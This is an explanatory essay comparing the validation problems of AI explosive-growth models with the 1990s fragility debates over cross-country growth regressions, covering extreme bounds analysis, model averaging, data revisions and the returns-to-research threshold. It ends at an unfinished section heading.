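# Can models of AI-driven explosive growth be validated? Lessons from cross-country growth regressions

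## Growth regressions, AI growth models and what it means to validate them

Economic growth is the yearly increase in an economy's output, adjusted for inflation. US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for about 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) starts from that record and asks whether artificial intelligence could raise the rate. Answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts two views. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30 percent every year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026), who doubt the high figures, collect several of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and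 the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly during the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

Some of the high figures come from mathematical models. The dispute among economists over growth regressions in the 1990s is relevant to a model that predicts, say, 30 percent growth, because in both cases the conclusion depends on a theory, an equation and a few numbers. Economists in the 1990s advised governments based on such numbers, many of which shrank or changed sign when other researchers changed the control variables, the countries or the period. The author of an AI growth model also has to choose which forces to include. The questions raised about the regressions therefore still apply, but they need some adapting because the AI models describe growth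 that nobody has seen, whereas the regressions described past growth.

### What economists wanted from a growth regression

A growth regression is a statistical equation that relates countries' growth rates to their features. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Growth Empirics and Reality*, write its general form as

g_i = X_i γ + Z_i π + ε_i

The subscript i stands for a country, and g_i is the average yearly growth of its income per person over some period. X_i holds the features nearly every study included: a constant, the country's income at the start, its saving rate and its population growth. These come from the Solow model, the standard textbook account of growth, in which technology improves for reasons outside the model and saving builds up machines and factories. Z_i holds other factors the researcher thinks may cause growth, such as democracy, trade policy or inequality. The coefficients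 γ and π give the weight of each feature, and ε_i is the part of the country's growth the equation doesn't explain.

A researcher estimates the equation by finding the coefficients that make the unexplained parts as small as possible across all the countries together. If the coefficient on investment as a share of income is 0.1, countries that invested ten percentage points more grew about one percentage point a year faster than countries that were otherwise alike. This describes how countries differed, but policymakers wanted the stronger conclusion that a country would gain the extra point of growth if it raised its investment by ten points. Robert Barro made this kind of inference in 1996, in an example that Brock and Durlauf quote. He concluded from a cross-country regression that more democracy was not the key to growth, and that rich countries would help poor ones more by exporting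 property rights and free markets than by exporting their political systems.

Brock and Durlauf doubt the assumptions behind that step. The first is that the equation contains the right features. The second is that its coefficients hold in every country, and they ask whether a change in an index of civil liberties really has the same effect on growth in the United States as in Russia. The third is that the policy causes the growth, which they think nobody can establish without knowledge from outside the regression. To address the first concern, economists could already use extreme bounds analysis, which re-estimates a coefficient with many sets of controls to see whether it ever changes sign or loses significance.

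### The two equations inside most AI growth models

AI growth models look different on the page. Most combine an equation for ideas with an equation for tasks, and both appear in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The first is the idea production function:

dA/dt = ν R^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, roughly the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. R is research input, which covers scientists, laboratories and computing. The constant ν only converts units. The exponent λ determines how much the output of new ideas rises when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the number of new ideas per year. If λ is below 1, doubling research less than doubles that number, because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

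The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, ν R^λ A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. In such a model, which economists call semi-endogenous, research drives growth, but growth fades unless research input keeps growing.

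The two exponents combine into the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of research input eventually yields. With r = 0.5, permanently doubling research input eventually raises technology by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. Much of the argument over AI is about whether r exceeds the threshold at which automated research could keep accelerating by itself. Notation differs between papers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write β for 1−φ, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use φ for what is written here as 1−φ.

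The second equation treats production as what Latham-Proença (2026) describes as a long list of necessary tasks, of which machines gradually learn to do more. The idea goes back at least to a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira. In the notation of Korinek and colleagues,

Y = ( Σ ω_i^(1/σ) · y_i^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here i indexes tasks instead of countries. Y is total output, y_i is the amount of task i done, ω_i is the task's initial share of spending, and Σ is the sum over all tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, define automation as the switch from people to machines.

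The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, meaning how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that machines cannot do are weak links that limit total output. For example, if σ is 0.5 and machines supply unlimited quantities of the tasks that used to take half of all spending, while the quantities of the remaining tasks stay fixed, total output doubles and then stops rising. If the automated tasks used to take 90 percent of spending, the limit is a tenfold increase. In practice, the workers whom machines replace would move to the remaining tasks, which would raise the limit somewhat but not remove it. If σ is 2, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited.

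The equations form a feedback loop because new ideas make people and machines more productive at their tasks, and part of the resulting output pays for research. Research also consists of tasks, so AI may raise R as well as y_i.

### How replacing workers with machines could speed growth up

In an ordinary growth model, the economy invests output in new machines, which produce more output. This feedback weakens because the number of workers does not grow with the number of machines. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, explains that the existing workers eventually have about as many machines as they can use, so one more adds very little. Nobody can invest this year's output in a larger adult workforce next year. But if a machine can do a worker's whole job, the scarce input becomes accumulable,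 meaning that an economy can get more of it by reinvesting what it produces.

Trammell and Korinek start from the extreme case in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes. If each machine produces output worth m machines a year, and the economy saves a share s of its output and loses a share d of its machines to wear each year, the stock of machines eventually grows at the rate sm − d. With illustrative values of 1.2 for m, 30 percent for s and 6 percent for d, growth settles at 30 percent a year without any new ideas. If technology improves so that m rises steadily, the growth rate rises each year. In their example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. If the machines also do the research that raises m, this feedback can make growth faster still.

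Davidson sees a precedent for explosive growth in the distant past. For thousands of years, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. On this account, AI systems would restart the loop by taking the place of the missing people. The precedent is only as reliable as the estimates of ancient output. The loop also needs inputs that an economy can multiply, unlike land. Trammell and Korinek show that a fixed natural resource can turn ever-accelerating growth into fast but steady growth.

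### Explosive growth is one thing and a singularity another

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product, the total output of all countries, above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, have in mind growth about ten times today's rate. They require world product in some year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes mere recoveries. If a disaster cut world output by 40 percent and output then grew by 50 percent in a year, the growth rate would pass 30 percent, but output would still be 10 percent below its old peak.

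It is easy to miss how large a growth rate of 30 percent a year is. Moll and Imas recommend thinking in levels first. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich in the same period has grown by 16.6 percent a year. At 30 percent, the tenfold increase takes less than nine years.

A model has a singularity if its output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens when growth is hyperbolic, which in the simplest case means that output Y obeys dY/dt = aY^c with c above 1. The growth rate then rises with the level of output, and if it starts at g, output becomes infinite after 1/((c−1)g) years. If growth starts at 3 percent and c = 2, growth passes 30 percent in year 30 and output becomes infinite after 33 years. If c = 1.1, the singularity is 333 years away, and growth stays below 10 percent for the first 233 years. By contrast,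 the economy of self-copying machines described above grows at 30 percent forever without a singularity.

Proving that a model contains a singularity is little help in predicting the coming decades. Jones and Tonetti have one calibration in which incomes become infinite in finite time, but they still describe the explosion as notably slow. Infinite output is impossible, but that doesn't refute a forecast of 30 percent growth, because a model can be fairly accurate up to some level of output and useless beyond it.

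### Where the numbers come from

Economists estimate the coefficients of a growth regression from data on the growth they want to explain, and each estimate has a margin of error. Modellers of AI growth mostly calibrate their parameters, taking each one from an outside study or choosing it so that the model reproduces a known fact. They have little choice, because no data exist on economies in which machines do most of the work.

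Korinek and colleagues are unusually open about where their numbers come from, and print a source beside each one. Some are measurements, such as the share of American workers who hold cognitive jobs, 62.4 percent, which comes from the government's Current Population Survey. Others are openly assumed, such as the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by 2030, which they put at 20, 30 or 50 percent depending on the scenario. The elasticity σ falls in between: they set it at 0.5, a value that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo assumed in 2022 based on Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. The new model uses the same number for how well a contract review by an AI system replaces one by a lawyer. It may be about right there too, but the correct value could be different for single pieces of work than for occupations. Neither a margin of error around Humlum's estimate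 nor a thousand runs of the model with values close to 0.5 would account for that risk.

### "If" and "will"

Much of the confusion about AI growth models comes from readers who overlook the condition a result depends on. Jones asks what would happen if machines could perform every task a human can. Any answer is conditional, and becomes an unconditional forecast only when somebody estimates how likely that condition is to be met, and by when. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. RAND, the American policy research organisation, gives a similar warning about scenarios from its own growth model.

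Summaries of growth models tend to omit the modelers' warnings. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) includes GATE, a model from Epoch AI, in a table of growth forecasts at 30 percent a year. Lower on the same page, Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, who does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Erdil explains that the model produces this figure with some reasonable parameter values, but that his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong. The figure in the table is therefore a model result under particular assumptions rather than Erdil's forecast.

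Moll and Imas question whether five assumptions will hold that they say are all needed for double-digit growth to come soon, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on what machines produce. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the previous ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. This reasoning is sound only if all five are necessary, which is open to question. One of them is that AI automates research, but Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically.

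Testing the two sorts of claim also requires different evidence. If growth is 2 percent in a year when machines cannot yet do everything, that counts against a forecast of 10 percent for that year, but not against a claim about what happens once machines can do everything.

### Four tests a model can face

Internal consistency is the easiest test to pass. A model passes if its conclusions follow from its assumptions and are not impossible. Moll and Imas, both sceptics, show that an extended version of the undergraduate Solow model produces a growth explosion from innocent-looking parameter values. Models without an explosion are just as consistent. The test can also reveal results that the author built in. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot generate a singularity, because it assumes the gains from AI on each task and research does not feed back into those gains. The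 model is therefore not evidence against a singularity.

Sensitivity testing did the most damage to the growth regressions. It means changing a model's parameters or structure and checking whether the conclusion still holds. A conclusion is robust if it holds under reasonable changes and fragile otherwise. Changing the inputs alone can matter a great deal. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known papers that put different inputs into the same formula and reach very different conclusions. Structure is harder to vary because there is no natural list of possible models. Someone also has to decide which changes are reasonable, since any conclusion will fail if the range of changes is wide enough.

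A parameter is identified if unlimited data would single out one value for it. Suppose that for decades research input has grown by 3 percent a year and technology by 1 percent. In the idea production function, growth that steady requires 3λ to equal 1−φ, so λ = 1 with 1−φ = 3 fits perfectly, and so does λ = 0.1 with 1−φ = 0.3. Another century of the same trends would not help anyone choose between these pairs, because the ratio r = λ/(1−φ) is one third in both. But if AI multiplied research input by ten overnight, technology growth would jump from 1 percent a year to 10 percent with the first pair and rise to only about 1.3 percent with the second. The eventual gain in technology would be the same, but much of it would come within years in the first case and take generations in the second. Trammell and Korinek point out that the best-known estimates give only the ratio, leaving open whether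 λ and 1−φ are both low or both high. Calibration can hide this problem, since a calibrated model has a value for every parameter whether or not any data could have supplied it.

Success on unseen data is the most demanding of the four. An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with data not used to build or fit it. A hindcast does this for the past, for instance by setting the parameters from data up to 1980 and then predicting growth over the following forty years. Models of explosive growth are hard to test this way because a good record at 2 percent growth only weakly supports a prediction of 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu, who think explosive growth is plausible, caution that predicting it means extrapolating economic models beyond the domain in which they have been validated.

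Waiting for new data may not settle the matter either. A model in which growth stays near 2 percent permanently implies the same GDP figures today as one in which it stays there only until machines take over the last essential tasks. Trammell and Korinek accept that the lack of visible effects in current data cannot refute theories in which automated research sets off the acceleration, since those theories predict hardly any warning. By the same reasoning, years of ordinary growth do little to confirm the sceptical models. A useful test needs some quantity for which the models' predictions differ before their GDP predictions do. Candidates include capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock, both of which William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, has examined for signs of an approaching acceleration.

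## How cross-country growth regressions fared when specifications and data changed

By the early 1990s, economists had published regressions supporting dozens of supposed causes of growth. Readers could not tell how many unpublished regressions lay behind each published one. *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (Sala-i-Martin 1997) notes that economists usually report only some of the regressions they run, and not necessarily a random selection. A published result might therefore have held only with the controls its author chose.

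Ross Levine and David Renelt had checked this a few years earlier. In *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (1992), they used a version of extreme bounds analysis, which the econometrician Edward Leamer had developed in the 1980s, to test the causes of growth other economists had proposed.

### Levine and Renelt's test

Their equation splits the list of causes in two, so that one variable at a time can stand trial:

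g_i = X_i γ + β M_i + Z_i π + ε_i

M_i is the variable under test, and β is the coefficient in dispute. X_i contains the variables that appear in every regression. *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions* (Minier, 2007) lists four: investment as a share of GDP, initial income per person, initial secondary-school enrolment, and population growth. Z_i contains up to three further controls from a pool of common indicators of fiscal policy, trade, money and political stability. *The Levine and Renelt (1992) Data Set* covers 119 countries, with growth measured from 1960 to 1989, or from 1974 to 1989 for variables with shorter records.

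The researcher estimates β with no controls from the pool, then with each control alone, then with every pair and every trio. A pool of ten controls would give 176 regressions for a single variable. Each regression yields an estimate of β and a standard error, which measures the estimate's imprecision. The lower extreme bound is the lowest value of the estimate minus two standard errors across all regressions, and the upper bound is the highest value of the estimate plus two standard errors. The variable is robust if both bounds have the same sign, and fragile otherwise.

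Suppose the estimates of β run from 0.02 to 0.06, each with a standard error of 0.005. The bounds are 0.01 and 0.07, so the variable passes. One more regression, with an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.015, would move the lower bound to −0.01, and the variable would fail even though every estimate was positive.

By Minier's count, Levine and Renelt examined more than 30 variables besides the ones they always included, and none had a robust correlation with growth. Only investment, initial income and secondary schooling, which were among the variables they always included, did. The summary that the World Bank publishes with the data singles out the investment share's correlation with growth, and adds that the investment share also had a robust correlation with trade as a share of GDP.

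Levine and Renelt thought that policy as a whole appeared to matter for growth, but that almost no single indicator of it had a strong relationship with growth independent of the others. Countries with high inflation also tend to have distorted exchange rates and large deficits, which makes the effects hard to separate in a regression. In a companion paper, *Cross-country studies of growth and policy*, they cautioned readers against placing too much confidence in existing findings.

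### How one control can reverse a coefficient

An invented example with four countries shows how a coefficient can change sign without any error in the data.

| Country | Trade, % of GDP | Investment, % of GDP | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 1.0 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 4.5 |
| D | 80 | 30 | 4.0 |

A regression of growth on trade alone gives a coefficient of 0.055, so a country that trades ten percentage points more grows 0.55 points faster. When investment is added as a control, the regression in effect compares countries that invest equally, A with B and C with D. In each pair, the country with 20 points more trade grows half a point more slowly. The coefficient on trade therefore falls to −0.025, and investment gets a coefficient of 0.2. An extreme bounds test would classify trade as fragile because its coefficient changes sign.

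The number a government should use depends on why the trading countries invest more. If trade leads firms to invest, opening to trade lowers growth by 0.025 per point directly but raises it by 0.08 through investment, for a total effect of 0.055, as in the first regression. If C and D invest more for an unrelated reason, such as thriftier households, the right number is −0.025. The table is the same in both cases, so no further regression on these four rows could distinguish them.

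In Levine and Renelt's results, trade may have contributed to growth through investment, since trade had a robust link with investment and investment had one with growth. Because they held investment constant throughout, their test could not detect any effect of trade on growth that came through investment.

### Sala-i-Martin's reply

Sala-i-Martin thought the test was at fault because a variable was almost certain to fail it. If the estimates of a coefficient have any spread around zero, running enough regressions will produce one with the wrong sign. He proposed looking at the whole distribution of estimates instead of only its two ends.

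He collected 63 variables, preferring those measured near 1960 so that later growth could not have influenced them. Every regression included income, life expectancy and primary-school enrolment, all measured in 1960. In the first round he left out the average investment rate, which left 59 variables to test. He combined each of them with every possible trio of the other 58, for 30,856 regressions per variable and about 1.8 million in total. A second round, with investment in every regression, brought the total close to the four million in the paper's title. Computing power limited the design, because his computer could run only about 2,000 regressions a minute, and letting every control vary freely in regressions of the same size would have taken about four years.

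For each regression he calculated how much of the coefficient's probability distribution lay on one side of zero. He then averaged these figures, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better, and counted a variable as strongly related to growth if its average exceeded 95 percent. Of the 59 variables, 21 passed, including investment in equipment, the number of years a country had been open to trade, the rule of law, exchange-rate distortions, distance from the equator, location in sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America, and several religions. Government spending, inflation and most measures of financial development did not pass.

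On the same data, only one variable out of 59 passed the extreme bounds test, the Confucian share of the population. That variable is zero in most countries, and Sala-i-Martin regarded it as little more than a label for the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Equipment investment failed even though it was significant in 99.97 percent of its regressions, all but about ten. The overall investment rate, the main variable to pass Levine and Renelt's earlier test, was significant in 97 percent of regressions but failed with the new pool of controls. So even a pass in an extreme bounds test depends on which controls the researcher puts in the pool.

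The new rule has the opposite weakness, since a few regressions can be enough for a variable to pass. The number of revolutions and coups is one of the 21 variables that passed, yet it was significant in fewer than 3 percent of its regressions. It passed because a few regressions fitted so well that they received nearly all the weight. With equal weights, its score drops from above 99 percent to about 70. Sala-i-Martin reported this himself and named three other variables that fail without the weights: civil liberties, mining and war. He also conceded that a regression may fit well for a bad reason, such as growth influencing one of its variables.

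In *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions*, Hoover and Perez (2004) tested both rules on artificial growth data. They had chosen which variables mattered, so they could check whether each rule recovered them. Levine and Renelt's rule seldom accepted a false cause, but it missed most of the true ones. Sala-i-Martin's rule found the true causes but also accepted many false ones, and Hoover and Perez called it "undiscriminating" in the working-paper version. A third method, which starts from a regression with many candidate variables and removes the ones that contribute nothing, did better than both. It found most of the true causes and accepted false ones at close to the intended rate. The simulation was a favourable test for all three methods because they could express its true equation.

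### Averaging over all the models

Bayesian model averaging puts the weighting on a firmer footing. A model here means one particular list of variables. The researcher gives every model a prior probability and updates it according to how well the model fits. Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, use weights of the form

P(M_j | data) ∝ P(M_j) · N^(−k_j/2) · SSE_j^(−N/2)

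P(M_j) is the prior probability of model j, N is the number of countries, k_j is the number of variables in the model, and SSE_j is the sum of its squared errors. A better fit raises the model's weight, and each extra variable lowers it. A variable's posterior inclusion probability is the sum of the weights of all the models that contain it. This is the probability, given the data, that the variable belongs in the equation.

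Fernandez, Ley and Steel (2001), in *Model uncertainty in cross-country growth regressions*, started by giving every model equal probability. The title of an earlier version by Steel and Ley (1999), *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, indicates the scale. The 2001 paper found that the probability was spread widely over many models, so no single regression deserved the confidence a typical paper placed in it. Averages also predicted data outside the estimation sample better than single models did. The paper broadly agreed with Sala-i-Martin that some variables help to explain growth.

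Sala-i-Martin and his two co-authors worked with 67 variables and 88 countries. The variables can be combined in about 150 billion billion ways, so they sampled 89 million regressions. They assumed in advance that a good model has about seven variables, which gives each variable a prior inclusion probability of 7/67, or 10.4 percent. For 18 variables, the probability rose once the data were taken into account. Location in East Asia had the highest probability, at 82 percent, followed by primary schooling in 1960 at 80 percent, the price of investment goods in the early 1960s at 77 percent, and initial income at 69 percent. The probability for the eighteenth, government consumption, rose so little that it still rounds to 10.4 percent.

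These figures are more informative than a pass or a fail. Initial income was significant in only 30 percent of regressions, so it would fail an extreme bounds test. But the regressions in which it was insignificant fitted the data badly, so averaging gives them almost no weight.

Two details are less comforting. Once the price of investment goods was among the candidate variables, the investment share in 1961 became insignificant and took the wrong sign. Levine and Renelt had used a long average rather than this early-period measure, but the result is still poor for the variable that did best in their test. The ranking also depends on the assumed size of a good model. If the expected number of variables rises from 7 to 28, East Asia falls from 82 to 46 percent, the Confucian share of the population rises from 21 to 78, and mining rises from 12 to 76. The authors doubt that many economists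 believe in models that large, but the figure of seven was not derived from growth data either.

### The same decades with revised incomes

All these studies took the income figures as given. Most of the figures came from the Penn World Table, which estimates incomes in a form that can be compared across countries. Its compilers revise past figures as they correct errors and obtain better price surveys. Ciccone and Jarociński, in *Determinants of Economic Growth* (2010), repeated the averaging with three successive versions of the table, keeping the same period, 1960 to 1996, and the same 67 candidate variables.

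| Variable | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of investment goods | 77% | 98% | 2% |
| Share of land in the tropics | 57% | 70% | 5% |
| Fertility | 3% | below 18% | 91% |

The table gives posterior inclusion probabilities. Under the rule that Sala-i-Martin and his co-authors used, versions 6.1 and 6.2 together yield 23 determinants of growth, but the two versions disagree about 13 of them. Much of the disagreement remains under a stricter threshold of 50 percent. Ten variables exceed it in at least one of the two versions, and for eight of these the revision moves the probability by more than 40 percentage points, from likely to unlikely or the reverse. Malaria qualified as a determinant in version 6.0 but in neither of the later versions. By then the economist Jeffrey Sachs had used the malaria result to estimate what the disease costs poor countries.

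Small data revisions were enough to cause these reversals. The correlation between the growth rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2 is 93.3 percent, but the large exponent in the weighting formula magnifies small differences in fit. With 88 countries, a model's weight is proportional to its sum of squared errors raised to the power −44. If a revision lowers that sum by 1.5 percent for every model containing some variable, the variable's weight relative to the others rises by a factor of 0.985^(−44), or about 1.9. Ciccone and Jarociński illustrate this with models of one variable each. In version 6.1, years of openness to trade explains 33 percent of the variation in growth and gets a probability of 84 percent, while the sixth-best variable explains 25 percent and gets 0.6 percent. In version 6.2, the probability for years of openness falls to 3 percent, and the probability for the East Asia indicator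 rises from 6 to 97 percent.

The three versions cover 88, 84 and 79 of the countries, so some of the disagreement might come from countries dropping out. But a further check of the method's sensitivity kept the sample fixed, using 30 artificial data sets made by adding small random errors to the version 6.1 growth rates. The artificial growth rates had a correlation above 97.5 percent with the originals, higher than the correlation between versions 6.1 and 6.2. Nearly half of the 67 variables still counted as determinants of growth in some of these data sets and not in others. Switching to the World Bank's income estimates for 1975 to 1996 also greatly changed the results for the leading variables.

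Grouping the variables by theory helped only partly. A government might not care whether the equation contains fertility or population growth if both stand for the same force. But of the seven theory groups with a probability above 50 percent in version 6.1 or 6.2, five had probabilities that differed by more than 40 percentage points between the two versions. Ciccone and Jarociński concluded that the results of growth research depend on the choice of variables when the list is short and on small measurement errors when it is long.

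Rockey and Temple (2016), in *Growth econometrics for agnostics and true believers*, revisited the argument about "agnostic" averaging, in which the researcher treats every candidate variable alike beforehand. They used newer versions of the Penn World Table and a less agnostic approach. Economists may have good reason to include initial income in every growth equation. Doing so leaves fewer models to compete, so small changes in fit should matter less. But some of the stability of the results then comes from the assumption, and a reader who doesn't share it has no reason to accept them.

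Testing a growth regression on data from later years is separate from testing it on revised data. Bruns and Ioannidis (2019) note that the model-averaging studies concentrate on particular growth periods, so it is unclear whether the same variables would explain growth in other periods.

### Curved relationships and unusual countries

Regressions can differ in functional form as well as in their controls. Levine and Renelt assumed linear relationships, in which an extra point of taxation changes growth by the same amount in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one, and in Mexico as in Germany. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line fitted to it may be nearly flat, and small changes to the regression may easily change its slope.

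Minier repeated their procedure on their data and relaxed this assumption in three ways. When she added the square of the variable under test, government expenditure, income taxes and total trade became robust. When she let the effect vary with a country's initial income, four indicators of spending and taxation became robust. When she kept only the poorest three quarters of the countries, five variables were robust, four of them fiscal. Higher spending and taxes were associated with slower growth, especially at low incomes. Trade was negatively associated with growth at low volumes and positively at high volumes, which a straight line cannot represent.

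*A non-linear sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2000), by Kalaitzidakis, Mamuneas and Stengos, reached a similar conclusion by allowing the control variables to have non-linear effects. Exchange-rate distortions and unstable domestic credit then had robust negative effects. Part of the fragility that Levine and Renelt found therefore came from their assumption that the controls had linear effects. These results call for some caution, because each new functional form gives a variable another chance to appear robust, and Minier acknowledges that she arbitrarily chose the income levels at which to split the sample.

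A few unusual countries can also change a regression's results. In *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, Sturm and de Haan (2005) re-used Sala-i-Martin's data, estimated the pattern most countries share, and left the countries far from it out of the final estimate. In the basic equation, these outliers were Botswana, Guyana, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Dropping them changed that equation little, but outliers mattered much more for some of the variables they then added one at a time. Growth in a country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) went from clearly insignificant to highly significant when nine countries were dropped. No variable lost its significance in these comparisons.

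Sturm and de Haan then applied Sala-i-Martin's rule with equal weights. Sixteen variables passed under ordinary estimation and thirteen under outlier-resistant estimation, though the latter covered a smaller set of variables and used fewer controls. Some of these variables were significant in barely half of their regressions, so Sturm and de Haan also required significance in at least 90 percent of them. Six variables met both conditions under ordinary estimation and five under outlier-resistant estimation. Only years of openness to trade and investment in equipment met both conditions under both methods.

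Whether to drop an outlier depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. A badly measured country deserves little weight. But South Korea and Singapore are outliers because they grew so fast, and anyone who wants to understand rapid growth, as modellers of AI do, would lose the most informative cases by dropping them. Sturm and de Haan accept that an outlier may be well measured and follow a different pattern.

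Extreme cases can also cause the opposite problem by creating a result. Easterly (2003), in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, found that the association between growth and national policies depended on countries with extreme policies. The association also varied with the estimation method and did not appear as expected after countries opened to trade or reduced inflation. A coefficient that comes mainly from countries with very bad policies is of little use to a government considering a modest reform.

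### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging across models addresses uncertainty about which variables to include, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. For example, fast growth probably attracts investment. If so, a regression of growth on investment overstates the effect of investment on growth, and so does an average of a million such regressions. Investment's inclusion probability may even rise, because a variable that growth influences tends to fit well.

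The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects growth only through the cause under study. Brock and Durlauf discuss a well-known attempt by Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer, who used geography to isolate the effect of trade. Land area influences how much a country trades but is not affected by growth. However, larger countries may also be more ethnically divided or spend more on their armies, and either could affect growth independently of trade. Since one growth theory does not exclude another, somebody could always propose a further channel, and a researcher defending the instrument would have to argue that all such channels together are negligible.

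Bazzi and Clemens add that an instrument can look valid in one study but prove invalid in light of others. If one economist uses country size as an instrument for trade, another uses it for foreign aid, and country size does affect growth through both, then neither study is sound. They also present evidence that instruments only weakly related to the supposed cause may have produced spurious findings in important published work.

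In *Growth empirics in panel data under model uncertainty and weak exogeneity*, Moral-Benito (2016) tried to handle both problems together with an averaging method that allows for feedback from growth to its supposed causes and for fixed differences between countries. He found no robust determinant of growth in data from 1960 to 2000.

Differences between countries raise another difficulty. If a policy adds one percentage point to growth in half of the countries and subtracts one in the other half, a regression with a common coefficient will estimate an effect near zero, and so will an average over regressions with different controls. The general condition, which Brock and Durlauf state in terms of exchangeability, is that once the regression has accounted for its variables, a researcher should have no reason to expect the unexplained part of growth to be positive for Japan rather than for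 any other country. Anyone who knows some economic history will usually have such a reason. Following the same countries year by year is of limited help because political systems rarely change and annual growth mostly reflects booms and recessions.

Growth regressions also have too few countries for the number of variables proposed, and the number of countries won't grow much. Brock and Durlauf count more than 90 proposed causes of growth and at most about 120 countries, fewer once those with missing data are dropped. With 88 countries and 90 variables, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Even with 67 variables, Sala-i-Martin and colleagues found only one significant at the 10 percent level when all were included in a single regression. Model averaging gets round this by favouring small models, but its results then depend partly on that preference, which would matter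 less in a larger sample.

### The case for the defence

These results don't prove that the proposed causes are false. Brock and Durlauf point out that a true cause may look fragile because it has causes of its own. Suppose good courts raise growth, and a country's legal history determines how good its courts are. A regression with both variables may be unable to separate their effects, so the coefficient on courts may lose its significance or vary widely as controls change, even though courts do affect growth. Important causes of growth are likely to correlate with each other in this way, so a test that penalises correlation will tend to reject some of them. Sturm and de Haan cite a related warning from the economist Jonathan Temple that variables that affect growth through investment or schooling may look fragile in a regression that already holds that channel constant. Temple adds that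 robustness alone doesn't make a finding important, since a variable may have a precisely measured but tiny effect.

Some results held up better than the field's reputation suggests. When Ciccone and Jarociński grouped variables by theory, the Solow model's variables (initial income, population growth and capital accumulation) gave fairly consistent results across data revisions, both as a group and individually. These variables have the strongest theoretical support, which suggests that economists had more success where they knew beforehand what to look for.

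Initial income has perhaps held up best. At a given level of health and schooling, countries that were poorer in 1960 tended to grow faster afterwards. Sala-i-Martin found this relationship significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions, with a coefficient implying that a country closes about 1.8 percent of the gap to its long-run path each year. But those regressions did not account for feedback from growth or for lasting differences between countries. When Moral-Benito accounted for both, he could not distinguish the rate from zero.

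## Estimates of the returns to research

The growth regressions had dozens of disputed coefficients, whereas in many AI growth models one number, the returns to research r = λ/(1−φ), largely determines whether progress speeds up or fades once machines do the research. Published estimates range from about 0.25 for the US economy to about 7 for computer hardware.

### Why the threshold for software is 1

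Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers, and let A stand for the efficiency of the software. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input R is proportional to A. Putting this into the idea production function and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g_A ∝ A^(λ−(1−φ))

The growth rate rises with A if λ exceeds 1−φ, or equivalently if r exceeds 1. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder by more than the added workforce can offset, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

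If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, then 1−φ is 0.83 and each doubling of A takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 9 times as long as the first, so if the first takes six months, efficiency becomes infinite after about four and a half years. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes nearly five times as long as the first. A researcher would have to estimate r to within about 0.2 to tell these two cases apart.

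Software can still improve quickly for a while when r is below 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

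The timing again depends on both λ and r. If r is still 1.2 but λ is 0.5 instead of 1, efficiency becomes infinite after about 18 initial doubling times instead of 9.

### The threshold when machines also make the goods

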